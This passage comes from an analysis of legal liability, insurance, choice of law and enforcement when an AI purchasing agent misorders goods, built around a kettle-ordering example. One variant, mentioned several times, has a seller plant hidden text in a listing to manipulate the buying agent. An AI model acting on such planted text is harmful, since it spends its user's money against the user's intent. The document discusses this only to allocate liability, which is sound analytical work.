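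Shavell also points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that one party's care is enough to prevent the accident. Often two partial checks are better than one. If the wholesaler's check removed four-fifths of the errors that got past the supplier's, the expected loss would fall to €3.24 and the total to €3.84. Adding the employee's check would cost €4 and save only another €2.59. But combining checks only works if they fail for different reasons. If the wholesaler asks the buying agent, for example, the agent may confirm the same wrong number.

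Each party also knows or controls something the others don't. Only the retailer knows that it wants 500 kettles, though as Hadfield and Koh argue, no user can write instructions that cover everything. The supplier can change how the agent reads pack sizes and can see when the same error affects many customers. The wholesaler knows that a first-time buyer rarely orders 500 cartons, and in variant C it planted the hidden text.

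*Delegation Rights* (2026) divides responsibility roughly as follows. An agent's provider is responsible for actions outside what the user allowed and for missing logs. The account holder is responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings, and the platform for negligent security, among other things. The supplier would bear the loss on the kettle order, since the retailer had asked for 500. But if the retailer had asked for "enough kettles for Christmas", none of these duties would clearly cover the result.

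### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, whoever causes a loss pays for it, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than they should have. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the loss times its size. A supplier that saved ten cents by leaving out the quantity check would clearly be negligent under this test.

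Either rule would lead that supplier to install the check. Under strict liability, the check cuts its expected cost from €81 to €16.30. Under negligence, the supplier pays ten cents for the check and then owes nothing. The remaining expected loss of €16.20 falls on the supplier under strict liability and on the retailer under negligence.

That difference may not matter much between a supplier and its own customers. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that if customers know how risky each seller is, sellers have a reason to be careful even when they aren't liable, because customers treat the expected loss as part of the price and avoid careless sellers. If customers know only the average risk, a careful seller can't charge more than a careless one, so the careless one has no reason to improve. Judging by Anthropic's office market, users of AI agents look much more like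 the second group.

Strict liability is also easier to apply because a court needs to determine only what caused the loss and how large it was. In a negligence claim, the court must also work out what a check would have cost and how well it would have worked. Schäfer and Schönenberger expect strict liability to bring more claims but cheaper ones.

The main weakness of making an agent's supplier cover every loss is that a retailer with a guaranteed refund has no reason to take precautions, such as setting a spending cap. The usual answer is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless retailer recovers nothing. The defence doesn't address how much people use their agents. Shavell proved that no rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to engage in a risky activity the right amount. For example, if a supplier charges a flat monthly fee and covers every loss, a retailer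 with a sensible cap can keep giving its agent riskier orders at no extra cost.

### The loss on the user

Contract law usually starts by placing the loss on the user, as do OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms and Visa's rule that cardholders answer for what their agents buy. The user chose to delegate, gets the goods and can limit what the agent spends. This approach also costs little to administer, because leaving the loss where it fell requires no lawsuit.

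The strongest objection here to making users bear every loss is that they can't fix the model, and the party that could build the ten-cent check gains nothing directly by building it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that people who bear full liability for an agent they create or operate will control it tightly and limit what it can do, but tight control over a €190,000 order is what the rule is supposed to encourage.

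Competition may push agent suppliers to prevent errors, because one whose agent keeps ordering cartons by mistake will lose customers. This is plausible for Walmart, which can test an agent on thousands of orders before relying on it, but less so for a shopper who makes ten purchases a year and may never see an error.

### Strict liability for suppliers

*Acting with AI* (2026) cites two legal scholars on strict liability. Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI undermines the usual assumptions about principals and agents so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable rule, and Morgan developed the idea in 2023 by comparing legal systems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also considers liability without proof of fault a workable option for AI, since it can be impossible to say whose fault an AI system's mistake was. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Gabriel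 Weil's related proposal to put risks on developers, though Weil was concerned with catastrophes.

But the supplier of an AI agent can't see what the user really wanted. If a retailer's agent orders 5,000 kettles and the price then falls, the retailer has a reason to claim that it only wanted 500. The supplier would have to investigate or pay, and it would pass the cost on in fees to all its customers, including those who write clear instructions. A reliable record of the instruction would solve much of this problem, and the contributory negligence defence would deal with some of the rest.

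*Acting with AI* favors keeping liability based on fault where a court can reconstruct how the user and the agent planned the task together. It accepts strict liability where the AI was merely a tool, and acknowledges that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of the joint planning is missing. Since suppliers hold most of the logs, a supplier that loses or deletes them should perhaps not benefit from a fault rule.

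### The loss on whoever lacks the safeguard

A third approach is to agree on a safeguard and put the loss on the party that hasn't adopted it. Wagman wants to decide in advance who bears the loss, based on who can prevent it most cheaply, and points to how the US card industry introduced EMV chip cards. The chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes a copied card nearly useless.

*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes how liability for card fraud in US shops changed in October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss. Afterwards, the merchant bore the loss from a counterfeit card if the bank had issued a chip card and the merchant had no terminal that could read it. If both or neither had adopted the chip, the bank still bore the loss.

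In the first year, merchants' loss rate from fraud on in-store payments without a PIN rose sixfold. The overall fraud rate on magnetic-stripe payments had not risen, so the increase came mainly from the new rule. Merchants lost more than $9 per $10,000 of stripe payments but about two cents per $10,000 of chip payments, which gave them a strong reason to change terminals.

The change also hurt some merchants who had done what the networks asked. A new terminal needed certification before it could take chip payments, and smaller shops in particular had to wait. Until their terminals were certified, they bore the same losses as merchants who had not upgraded. Visa later stopped banks from passing on counterfeit losses under $25 and limited them to ten counterfeit claims per account. Meanwhile, fraud grew in online payments, where the chip gave no protection.

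A similar rule for agents could require the buying agent to attach its user's instruction to the order, and the selling agent to compare the two. In the kettle case, the wholesaler's software would compare "500 kettles" with an order for 500 cartons of ten. If it ignored the attached instruction, the wholesaler would bear the loss. If the retailer's agent had not attached the instruction, the retailer would bear the loss and could seek compensation from the agent's supplier. If both or neither had adopted the safeguard, the ordinary rules would apply.

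A chip gives a yes or no answer, but many instructions can't be checked that way. Wagman notes that a signed mandate proves what the user authorised but can't show that the agent understood it. Numbers, sizes and dates are easy to compare, though, and many of the errors in shopping tests involve them.

Somebody would also have to impose the rule. Card networks could do it by contract, but the retailer, the wholesaler and the California company have no common set of rules. Losses could also move to wherever the rule doesn't apply, as fraud did, and most agent orders still go through ordinary web pages. Wagman expects the companies writing the payment protocols to handle liability badly because each wants someone else to bear the loss. Worldpay says EMVCo, which maintains the chip standard, has a task force on agent payments. American Express's promise to cover errors by registered agents already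 works in a similar way.

### When the liable party can't pay

These rules all assume that the liable party can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than $30,000. They therefore take too little care, and may take up activities they should have avoided.

Suppose the retailer's supplier is a start-up with €20,000. Under strict liability, the quantity check cuts its expected payment per order from €20 to €4, a saving of €16. If the check costs €18 per order, the start-up won't install it, even though it would prevent €64.80 of expected loss. A negligence rule does better because a supplier with the check owes nothing, so the start-up would pay €18 to avoid an expected payment of €20.

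That advantage doesn't always hold. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money rather than effort. In this example, the check costs so little compared with €20,000 that the sums hardly change.

A company with few assets also has less reason to insure. If the start-up bought cover for the full €81,000, about three-quarters of the premium would pay for losses it could not have paid itself. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring such companies to hold enough money or insurance before they can operate. This can keep out small companies that would have been useful. Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Otherwise it makes them less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes.

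### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers have been narrowing their cover for AI in 2026. In January, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, the basic cover most US businesses carry. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions define generative AI broadly, as a model trained on data that can create content or responses, which would include the language models inside purchasing agents.

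These exclusions make little difference to the unwanted kettle order. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest of them as removing cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. An unwanted order is none of these, so the basic policy wouldn't have paid for it anyway. The exclusion would matter if an agent ordered the wrong chemical and somebody got hurt.

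Technology errors-and-omissions insurance is more relevant, since it covers a software company's liability to others when its product fails. Fenwick notes that such policies could cover software errors involving AI, even if they don't mention AI. This kind of policy might pay if the retailer won its claim against the California company. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through errors-and-omissions policies too. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes "absolute" exclusions that apply to any product incorporating AI and any statement by a chatbot or virtual agent. A company that sells purchasing agents could claim for almost nothing under a policy with such an exclusion.

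The retailer is probably uninsured for the €81,000, because liability insurance generally pays what a company owes to people it has harmed, not the cost of its own bad purchases. Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies may cover some business interruption caused by AI, but the retailer's business wasn't interrupted. Variant C might give it a claim under a cyber policy if the insurer accepts that hidden text on a listing is a kind of hack. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents are raising new questions about what counts as a hack.

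Many companies may not know whether their insurance covers losses caused by AI. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company, DLTASKOP, wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, but the exclusions she describes are real. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far they reach. If an employee forgets to set a cap and an agent then orders too much, the insurer could blame the AI and the policyholder could blame the employee.

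A few insurers have instead added wording that confirms cover for AI, according to Zywave, which sells software to insurance brokers. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring would let Harbor see how much care its customers take, as Shavell's model requires, and it could charge a retailer without an order cap more than one with a cap.

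## Which country's law decides

In variant A of the kettle case, the retailer loses €81,000 under Singapore law but pays only €12,000 under German law. The two companies never agreed on which law would apply. If the retailer refuses to pay and the wholesaler sues it in Hamburg, the German court will split the dispute into separate questions and decide which country's law applies to each.

Two EU regulations supply most of the rules. Rome I, Regulation (EC) No 593/2008, covers contracts. Rome II, Regulation (EC) No 864/2007, covers claims outside contract, such as negligence. Both can lead a court to apply the law of a country outside the EU.

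| Question | What the court consults | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a contract, and what must each side do? | UN sales convention | The convention itself |
| Can the retailer undo the contract for mistake? | Rome I | Singapore |
| Could the agent bind the retailer? | Rome I or Germany's own rule on agents | Singapore, California or Germany |
| What does the supplier owe under its contract? | Rome I | The law named in the supplier's terms, otherwise California |
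| Does anyone owe damages outside contract? | Rome II | Usually the law of a related contract, otherwise that of the country where the loss occurred |

### The sale

Germany and Singapore are both parties to the 1980 UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG). It applies to most sales of goods between businesses in different member countries unless the buyer and seller exclude it. A German court applies it before turning to Rome I, which leaves older treaties in place.

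The CISG governs how a contract forms. The order for 500 cartons at €380 is definite enough to be an offer because it fixes the goods, the quantity and the price. The contract forms when the wholesaler's acceptance reaches the retailer. The convention has no rule for deciding whose act it is when a program sends a message.

It does have a rule on what messages mean, which could help the retailer in variant B. Under article 8, a statement means what its maker intended if the other side knew that intention or could not have been unaware of it. Otherwise, it means what a reasonable person in the other side's position would have understood. In variant A, a reasonable wholesaler would take 500 cartons to mean 500 cartons. In variant B, the selling agent suspected a mistake. If the buying agent had also written earlier that its user needed 500 kettles, the retailer could argue that its order meant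 50 cartons. If that argument succeeded, the retailer would owe €19,000 and would not need to undo the contract. The note alone wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show what the retailer wanted instead.

If the contract is for 500 cartons, the CISG also determines the remedies. The retailer has none, since the kettles are what its agent ordered. If the retailer refuses to take them, the wholesaler can demand the price, or end the contract and claim damages. A seller that claims damages must take reasonable steps to limit its loss, such as reselling the goods. The wholesaler's damages for the 450 surplus cartons might then be no more than the €22,500 profit it would have made on them. But the wholesaler can choose between the two, and it will probably prefer the price if the retailer can pay.

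If an agent doesn't reveal where its user is, the CISG may not apply. Under article 1(2), a court ignores the fact that the parties are in different countries if neither the contract nor anything they disclosed beforehand showed it. Suppose the Singapore wholesaler shipped from a warehouse in Bremen and its agent never mentioned Singapore. The retailer would think it was buying from a German company, so the CISG would not apply and Singapore law could govern the whole sale.

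### The mistake

The CISG doesn't cover the validity of a contract, so most German commentators conclude that national law decides whether a party can escape a contract because it declared something it didn't mean. The kettle order was for 500 cartons when the retailer wanted 50, so the court needs a national law of mistake. The commentators treat mistakes about the quality of the goods differently, because the CISG has its own rules on goods that don't match the contract.

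Under article 10 of Rome I, the law that would govern the contract if it were valid also decides whether it is valid. If the parties haven't chosen a law, article 4 applies the law of the country where the seller has its habitual residence, which for a company is the place of its central administration. The wholesaler runs its business from Singapore, so the German court must apply Singapore's test. Under that test, the retailer in variant A keeps the kettles and bears the loss.

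The retailer could argue that the contract is "manifestly more closely connected" with Germany, which would displace the usual rule, because the buyer and the delivery address are German. But this is true of every export to Germany, so if it were enough, the usual rule would never apply to those exports.

The retailer could also use article 10(2), which lets a party rely on its own country's law to show that it did not consent, if judging its conduct by the foreign law would be unreasonable. This mainly protects companies that stayed silent without knowing that the foreign law treats silence as agreement. The retailer's agent sent an order, which German law would also treat as the retailer's declaration. German law would let the retailer avoid the declaration afterwards, but article 10(2) is usually read as not covering avoidance.

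Singapore law also decides who has to prove what. In variant B, it would decide whether the retailer must prove that an employee read the note. The German court's own rules of evidence would largely govern how the retailer may prove it.

The buying agent effectively chose this law when it chose the seller. If it had bought the same kettles from a wholesaler in Seoul, the court would have applied Korea's test, and a retailer could have cancelled unless it had been grossly negligent. A purchasing agent that compares a dozen offers by price is also choosing among several countries' laws on mistake, without having been told to consider them.

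### What a German-law clause would change

Rome I lets the parties choose any country's law for all or part of the contract, even after a dispute has begun. If the retailer's order had included a German-law clause and the wholesaler's agent had accepted it, the clause would save the retailer €69,000 in variant A, provided the retailer acted promptly. The clause wouldn't exclude the CISG, which is part of German law, but the CISG leaves mistakes of this kind to national law.

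The clause would protect the wholesaler too. If its agent had listed the cartons at €38 instead of €380, the wholesaler could avoid the sale under German law, but would have to compensate the retailer for relying on it. Under Singapore law, it would have to show that the retailer knew of the mistake, or at least ought to have known.

Rome I also lets parties include rules in their contract that no state has enacted, although a court would still need a national law to fill the gaps. They could use the *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on harmonising private law. These principles let a party that made a serious mistake undo the contract if the other side has not yet reasonably acted in reliance on it, unless the mistaken party was grossly negligent. A retailer that noticed the order the next morning, before the wholesaler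 had packed anything, could undo the contract without arguing about what the wholesaler knew.

### Whether the agent could bind the retailer

Article 1(2)(g) of Rome I excludes the question whether an agent can bind its principal, so German courts use a German conflict rule for it. For an agent that acts as a business, the rule generally points to the country where the agent is based, if the other side could tell where that was. If not, the rule can point to the principal's country.

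The exclusion is better read as not covering software, because it concerns someone who has, or claims to have, authority from a principal, and software can't hold authority in that sense. The court then only has to decide whether the order was the retailer's own declaration. That question is part of whether a contract exists, so article 10 again leads to Singapore law. A court could instead read "agent" to mean anything that deals for somebody else, which would include a purchasing program.

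The result changes if the court treats the California supplier as the retailer's agent. If the wholesaler could see that a California company had placed the order, California law would decide whether the supplier could bind the retailer. If the order named only the retailer, German law would probably decide.

In the kettle case, all three laws would probably bind the retailer, so the choice among them may not matter. It could matter for a first order from an unknown buyer, when apparent authority is hard to prove.

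### Where the servers are

None of these rules depends on where the agent was running. The retailer's software might have run in Oregon on Monday and in Dublin on Tuesday, and neither company would have known. If server location decided the law, a supplier could change the law governing its customers' contracts by moving their agents to a cheaper data centre.

The 2005 UN convention on electronic communications presumes that a party's place of business is where the party says it is, unless the other side shows otherwise. Under article 6, a place does not become a party's place of business merely because the equipment behind its information system is there, and a web address ending in ".sg" doesn't by itself create a presumption that the business is in Singapore. The convention doesn't bind Germany, but Rome I's test of central administration gives the same result for companies. In the US,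 section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats a message as sent from the sender's place of business, wherever its computers are.

Rome I does refer to an agent's location in one rule, which covers formal requirements such as writing. When the parties are in different countries, a contract meets these requirements if it satisfies the governing law or the law of any country where a party or its agent was at the time. If a court treated a server's location as the agent's location, this would only give the contract another way to be valid.

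### Clauses that no person read

Companies often choose a governing law in their standard terms, usually that of their own country. Suppose the retailer's agent attaches a German-law clause to the order, and the wholesaler's agent attaches a Singapore-law clause to the acceptance. Rome I tests each clause under the law it names. Under German law, conflicting standard terms generally cancel each other out. Singapore courts, like English ones, have traditionally favoured the last set of terms sent before performance.

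Applying whichever terms were sent last works badly between agents. A salesperson eventually stops replying, but two programs that attach their own terms to every message could go on forever, and whose terms applied would depend on which program happened to send the last message.

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation that drafts treaties on conflicts of laws, addressed this problem in its 2015 principles on choice of law in commercial contracts. If the same clause prevails under both of the named laws, that clause applies. Otherwise the parties are treated as having made no choice of law. The principles don't bind courts, but a German court would probably also find no choice here. It would then apply Rome I's default rule, which leads to Singapore law. A seller that wants its own law therefore only has to attach a clause that conflicts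 with the buyer's.

If the agents do agree on a clause, Rome I requires the choice of law to be express or clearly demonstrated by the contract or the circumstances, but it doesn't require a person to have seen the clause. Two agents could choose the law of New York, or of a country that neither company has ever dealt with. The court would test the retailer's consent under the chosen law, which favours a seller that chooses a law with loose rules on consent. If the clause came from text that the wholesaler hid in the listing, the retailer would have a much better case under article 10(2), because it would be unreasonable to judge the retailer's conduct by a law chosen that way.

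A buying agent might also give up the German-law clause in exchange for a discount. Suppose the wholesaler offers 1% off a €19,000 order, or €190, if the buyer accepts Singapore law. If one order in 1,000 goes wrong as the kettle order did, the clause is worth about €69 per order to the retailer, so the agent should accept. If five orders in 1,000 go wrong, the clause is worth €345 and the agent should refuse. The agent can't make this choice sensibly without knowing its error rate, so the retailer should decide in advance which laws its agent may accept.

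A marketplace can avoid the conflict by naming one law for every sale between its users, but its rules then have to bind the users to each other as well as to the marketplace. UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on digital platforms and private law* (2026) mentions an English precedent for this, the House of Lords' 1896 decision in *Clarke v Dunraven*. The yacht *Satanita* had sunk another yacht at a regatta. The owners had never contracted directly with each other, but each had accepted the club's rules, and the court held that this bound them to one another. On the same reasoning, a seller and a buyer who had each accepted a marketplace's rules would be bound by its choice of law.

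For trades on financial exchanges, Rome I applies the single law that governs the exchange, even if the traders did not choose a law. It has no such rule for sales of ordinary goods such as kettles. A court could still apply the marketplace's law to such a sale, but only if the sale's tie to the marketplace's own contract clearly outweighed its tie to the seller's country.

### Claims outside contract

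Rome II normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the careless act took place or where its indirect consequences appear. That country is easy to identify when someone breaks a leg, but harder when a company loses money, because its head office, its bank account and the contract that caused the loss may be in three different countries.

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced this problem in *Universal Music v Schilling* (2016), after a mistake much like the carton mix-up. Universal had agreed to buy shares in a Czech record company, but a Czech lawyer left out part of a contract amendment, and the omission multiplied the intended price by five. Universal settled with the sellers, paid from a Dutch bank account and sued in the Netherlands. The court held that the Dutch account alone was not enough to locate the damage there. The loss had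 become certain in the Czech Republic, where Universal signed the settlement. The decision was about which court could hear the case, but Rome II is meant to be consistent with the EU's rules on jurisdiction.

The retailer's loss is linked to Germany by more than a bank account. The retailer is based there, received the surplus kettles there and resold them at €20 each. A negligence claim against the California supplier could therefore fall under German law, which generally doesn't protect against purely financial loss. But Rome II lets a court apply another country's law if the tort is manifestly more closely connected with that country, for example through an existing contract between the parties. The court could therefore apply the law governing the retailer's contract with the supplier to the negligence claim as well. Under terms like OpenAI's for European business customers, this would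 be Irish law.

In variant C, where the wholesaler planted hidden text, the retailer could also claim damages from the wholesaler for deception. Because this claim arises from dealings before the contract, article 12 of Rome II applies the law that governs the contract, which is Singapore law. If an outsider had planted the text, the retailer would have no contract with the outsider, and the location of the loss would determine which law applies.

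Two businesses can also agree in advance on the law for claims outside contract, but article 14 requires them to negotiate the agreement freely. A clause that a supplier imposes on every customer may fail this test. A clause that two agents bargained over might pass more easily, even if no person at either company knew about it.

### Consumers

The CISG generally excludes goods for personal or household use, so for a shopper, Rome I alone decides which country's law applies. Under article 6, the law of the consumer's home country governs the contract if the seller does business there or "by any means, directs such activities" to it, and the contract falls within those activities. The parties may choose another law, but the consumer keeps the mandatory protections of the home country. In the EU, these include the right to return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason,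 which would let the shopper undo many of an agent's mistakes.

A German shopper's agent can search shops all over the world, including many that have never tried to sell to Germans. Having a website that people in Germany can open isn't enough to show that a shop targets them. According to a declaration quoted in Rome I, a website's language and currency don't count. But in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted as evidence a language or currency not normally used in the seller's country, along with signs such as paying a search engine to reach customers abroad.

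The language a seller uses is weaker evidence of which countries it targets when an AI agent does the selling. A model can answer in German just because the buying agent wrote in German, so a German reply doesn't show that the seller is interested in the German market. A shop that pays to appear in the results that agents show German users is clearly seeking German customers. Courts will probably have to look more at such spending, and at whether the shop offers delivery to Germany.

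A shopper doesn't need to have seen the shop's advertising to be protected. In *Emrek* (2013), a German had heard from acquaintances about a French car dealer whose website targeted Germany, and the Court of Justice still protected him. That reasoning helps people who buy through agents, since they may never have heard of the shop before the agent orders from it.

A mistaken quantity can put this protection at risk. If a shopper in Munich asks for one kettle and the agent orders 500 cartons, the shopper looks like a business. Under EU case law, a buyer who gives the seller the impression of buying for business can lose consumer status. The CISG could also apply, because its exclusion for consumer purchases doesn't hold if the seller had no reason to know that the goods were for personal use. The shopper could argue that software created the impression, but a court that attributes the order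 to the shopper may also attribute the impression to them.

Travel bookings often fall outside article 6, which doesn't cover most transport contracts, or services that the consumer receives entirely in another country, such as a stay at a foreign hotel. If a flight leaves from or arrives in the traveller's country, article 5 applies that country's law to a booking like the €900 ticket for the wrong weekend. But the airline can choose the law of its own country in its terms. A traveller from Hamburg who flew to Singapore with a Singapore airline could therefore lose any right under German law to undo the booking because of a clause that only the agent had read.

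### In an American court

A US court would also apply the CISG to the kettle sale, since the United States and both companies' countries are parties to it. It would choose the law of mistake differently. Each state has its own choice-of-law rules, and many follow the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, published by the American Law Institute in 1971. Unlike Rome I, it has courts weigh several contacts, including where the parties negotiated, where they made the contract and where they are based. Two agents exchanging messages on rented servers don't negotiate anywhere in particular, so the first two contacts have little meaning.

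For sales of goods, the *Restatement* normally starts with the place where the seller must deliver. If the wholesaler had promised to deliver to Hamburg, this would favour German law, and the retailer could avoid the order. If the wholesaler only had to hand the kettles to a carrier in Singapore, Singapore law would apply. The court's own state law on sales may point to a different law, because the Uniform Commercial Code lets a state apply its own version to any transaction with an "appropriate relation" to the state.

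American courts also give the parties somewhat less freedom. The Code generally requires a reasonable relation between the transaction and the chosen law, so two agents couldn't pick a country at random. New York and California relax this rule by enforcing a choice of their own law in contracts worth $250,000 or more.

### Work on common rules

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting has no rule on choice of law, so a court can apply it only after deciding that the law of a state that has enacted it applies. Kern sees differing national laws as an obstacle to trade by AI agents and the Model Law as a way to fill the gap. Wide adoption would make the choice of law matter less. But article 8, on unexpected actions, is optional, so two states could both enact the Model Law and still disagree about variant B.

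The HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) raises the questions of where to locate the parties to an automated contract, what should connect the contract to a country when it has no choice-of-law clause, and how far traditional ideas about the formation and performance of contracts still fit. For businesses, Rome I already answers much of this because its rules are based on the companies rather than the machines. The report also raises a less settled question about how mandatory consumer protection should limit the freedom to choose a law. The EU's AI Act and new Product Liability Directive leave such questions open too.

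UNCITRAL is approaching the subject through digital platforms. According to UNCITRAL, speakers at its February 2026 colloquium in New York called for modern, harmonised rules on applicable law, particularly where transactions on a platform determine users' rights or affect outsiders. *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by the ICLRC, a Russian research centre that observed the July session, reports plans for a joint meeting with the HCCH in Vienna from 9 to 13 November 2026 and a follow-up in The Hague in January 2027. The topics were platforms, payments and digital assets as collateral. Contracts between agents weren't included, though rules for platforms would cover many of them.

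These bodies can struggle to agree even on a single rule. UNIDROIT is drafting principles on carbon credits, which are tradable certificates for cutting or removing greenhouse gas emissions. An HCCH expert group met three times in 2025 to work on the provision governing which law applies to the credits. The HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026) records that the two groups had still not agreed by March.

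At the same meeting, the HCCH's member states told its staff to keep monitoring AI and automated contracting, as far as resources allow, and to report in 2027. Anything beyond monitoring will need a separate decision, so a treaty on which law governs contracts between agents is probably years away.

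## Courts, arbitration and collecting across borders

If the wholesaler planted hidden text to push up the order, as in variant C, the retailer has a good case under every law compared so far. But if the retailer's agent paid the €190,000 in advance, getting it back requires a court with power over a Singapore company and a way to seize that company's money if it ignores the judgment.

### Which court will hear the claim

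Courts nearly always accept claims against a company based in their own country. The wholesaler can therefore sue in Hamburg for an unpaid bill and collect there. The retailer could also sue in Singapore, but would need lawyers there.

To sue at home, the retailer needs another link to Germany. The Brussels I Regulation lets a buyer sue an EU seller where the goods were or should have been delivered, but that rule doesn't cover a Singapore seller, so a Hamburg court would apply Germany's own code of civil procedure. If the wholesaler had promised delivery to Hamburg and the kettles never came, the court could hear the claim because the wholesaler should have performed there. In variant C, the retailer could use the rule for torts, which lets a victim sue where the harm occurred. In variants A and B, where the retailer wants its money back because of its own agent's mistake, the court might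 decline the case because any repayment would be due in Singapore.

German courts can also hear a claim because the defendant has assets in Germany, provided the dispute has enough connection with the country. A wholesaler with stock in a Bremen warehouse is much easier to collect from, since a bailiff could seize the stock.

Brussels I gives consumers more protection. They can sue at home if a business directs its activities to their country, even if the business is based outside the EU. The business can sue them only in their home country, and a clause agreed before the dispute can't take these rights away. But these rules exclude most transport contracts, so the traveller with the €900 ticket can't use them against the airline. If the flight left from Hamburg, a court there would probably still hear the case, because the airline had to perform the contract there. The traveller can use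 the consumer rules against the agent's supplier.

### Taking a judgment abroad

Three treaties could help a winner collect in another country. HCCH's *Convention of 30 June 2005 on Choice of Court Agreements* (2025) and the same organisation's list for its 2019 convention show who has joined the first two:

| Treaty | Germany | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 convention on court clauses | Party through the EU since 2015 | Party since 2016 | Signed in 2009, never ratified |
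| 2019 convention on judgments | Party through the EU since 2023 | Not a party | Signed in 2022, never ratified |
| 1958 New York Convention on arbitration | Party | Party | Party |

The 2005 convention protects clauses that give one country's courts the exclusive right to hear a dispute. If the sale had named the courts of Hamburg, a Singapore court would have to enforce their judgment without reconsidering the case, and could refuse only on limited grounds such as fraud. The convention doesn't cover contracts with consumers.

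Without such a clause, Singapore's judge-made rules apply. Its courts enforce a final foreign judgment for a fixed sum if the defendant was in the foreign country when the case began, took part in the case, or had agreed to be sued there. Delivering goods to that country isn't enough. So if the retailer sued in Hamburg under the rule for torts and the wholesaler never replied, the retailer would win a judgment that it couldn't enforce in Singapore.

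The wholesaler would find it easier to enforce a Singapore judgment in Germany. A German court would ask whether the Singapore court had jurisdiction by German standards, and whether Singapore enforces comparable German judgments. Under the UN sales convention, a buyer normally has to pay at the seller's place of business, so a Singapore judgment for the price would probably meet the jurisdiction requirement.

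The 2019 convention covers more situations, including non-exclusive clauses and many disputes with no clause at all, according to HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025). If the wholesaler had been in Manchester, a German judgment over undelivered kettles could qualify because the seller should have delivered them to Germany. Under article 5 of HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), this ground fails if the seller's activities clearly had no "purposeful and substantial connection" to that country. A seller whose agent had merely answered a message from a German buyer's agent might argue this. The place of performance doesn't count against consumers, so a shop can't use it to collect from a shopper abroad.

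Under state law, California courts generally enforce foreign money judgments against the California supplier, but they may refuse one that a customer obtained in breach of a contract clause sending disputes elsewhere. A German customer is better off if its contract is with the supplier's Irish subsidiary, because a German judgment is enforceable in Ireland under EU law.

The retailer and the wholesaler might also each sue in their own country. The 2019 convention lets a court refuse to recognize or enforce a judgment that conflicts with an earlier one, or with one from its own country, which favors the party that gets a judgment first. The HCCH has drafted a convention on parallel cases like these, and Conflict of Laws (2026) was still reporting on the consultation responses in July.

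### A clause that only the agents saw

A clause that names a court can decide whether the winner collects. The two agents may be the only ones who read it, and EU law doesn't require anyone to. In *El Majdoub* (2015), a German car dealer bought an electric car on a website, and the seller cancelled the sale. The seller's terms sent disputes to a court in Leuven, Belgium. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that clicking to accept terms could meet the requirement that such a clause be in writing, if the buyer could save and print the terms before the sale. An agent can save terms too, so a court would probably hold a business to a clause that its agent accepted.

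American courts usually ask whether the terms were conspicuous enough for a reasonable user to notice, and whether the user then did something to show agreement. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* notes that this doctrine developed around people browsing, clicking and reviewing, while an agent spreads those acts over time and several interfaces. A court could treat notice to the agent as notice to its user, or ask whether the user had expected the agent to accept legal terms.

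A clause choosing a court or arbitration usually remains valid even if the sale is invalid. The 2005 convention treats the clause as a separate agreement, and arbitration law generally does the same. The carton mix-up wouldn't affect a clause naming the courts of Singapore, so those courts would decide whether the retailer owed payment for 5,000 kettles. If the hidden text had made the buying agent accept the clause itself, the retailer could challenge the clause directly. But under the 2005 convention, the law of the chosen court's country decides whether the clause is void, and a dishonest seller would get to pick that country.

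### Arbitration

The New York Convention on arbitration has 172 parties, according to *Contracting States*, the list on the convention's website. Their courts must enforce a foreign tribunal's award unless a listed ground for refusal applies, such as an invalid agreement, lack of notice or a conflict with public policy. A tribunal's mistake about the kettle contract is not one of those grounds. The convention is the only one of the three treaties that would let the retailer collect in both Singapore and California.

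The convention requires a written agreement, and its examples date from the age of telegrams, but this is rarely a problem now. Singapore has joined the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications, which extends to arbitration agreements, and German law accepts messages that leave a record.

It is less certain whether an agent can agree to arbitrate for its user. If the law attributes the agent's messages to the retailer, the retailer has accepted the arbitration clause just as it has placed the order. But some countries are stricter about giving up the right to go to court. Swiss law, for example, requires a person to have special authority to accept arbitration for someone else. A court might not apply that rule to software, which isn't a legal agent, but a company can avoid the argument by stating in its own instructions which arbitration clauses its agent may accept.

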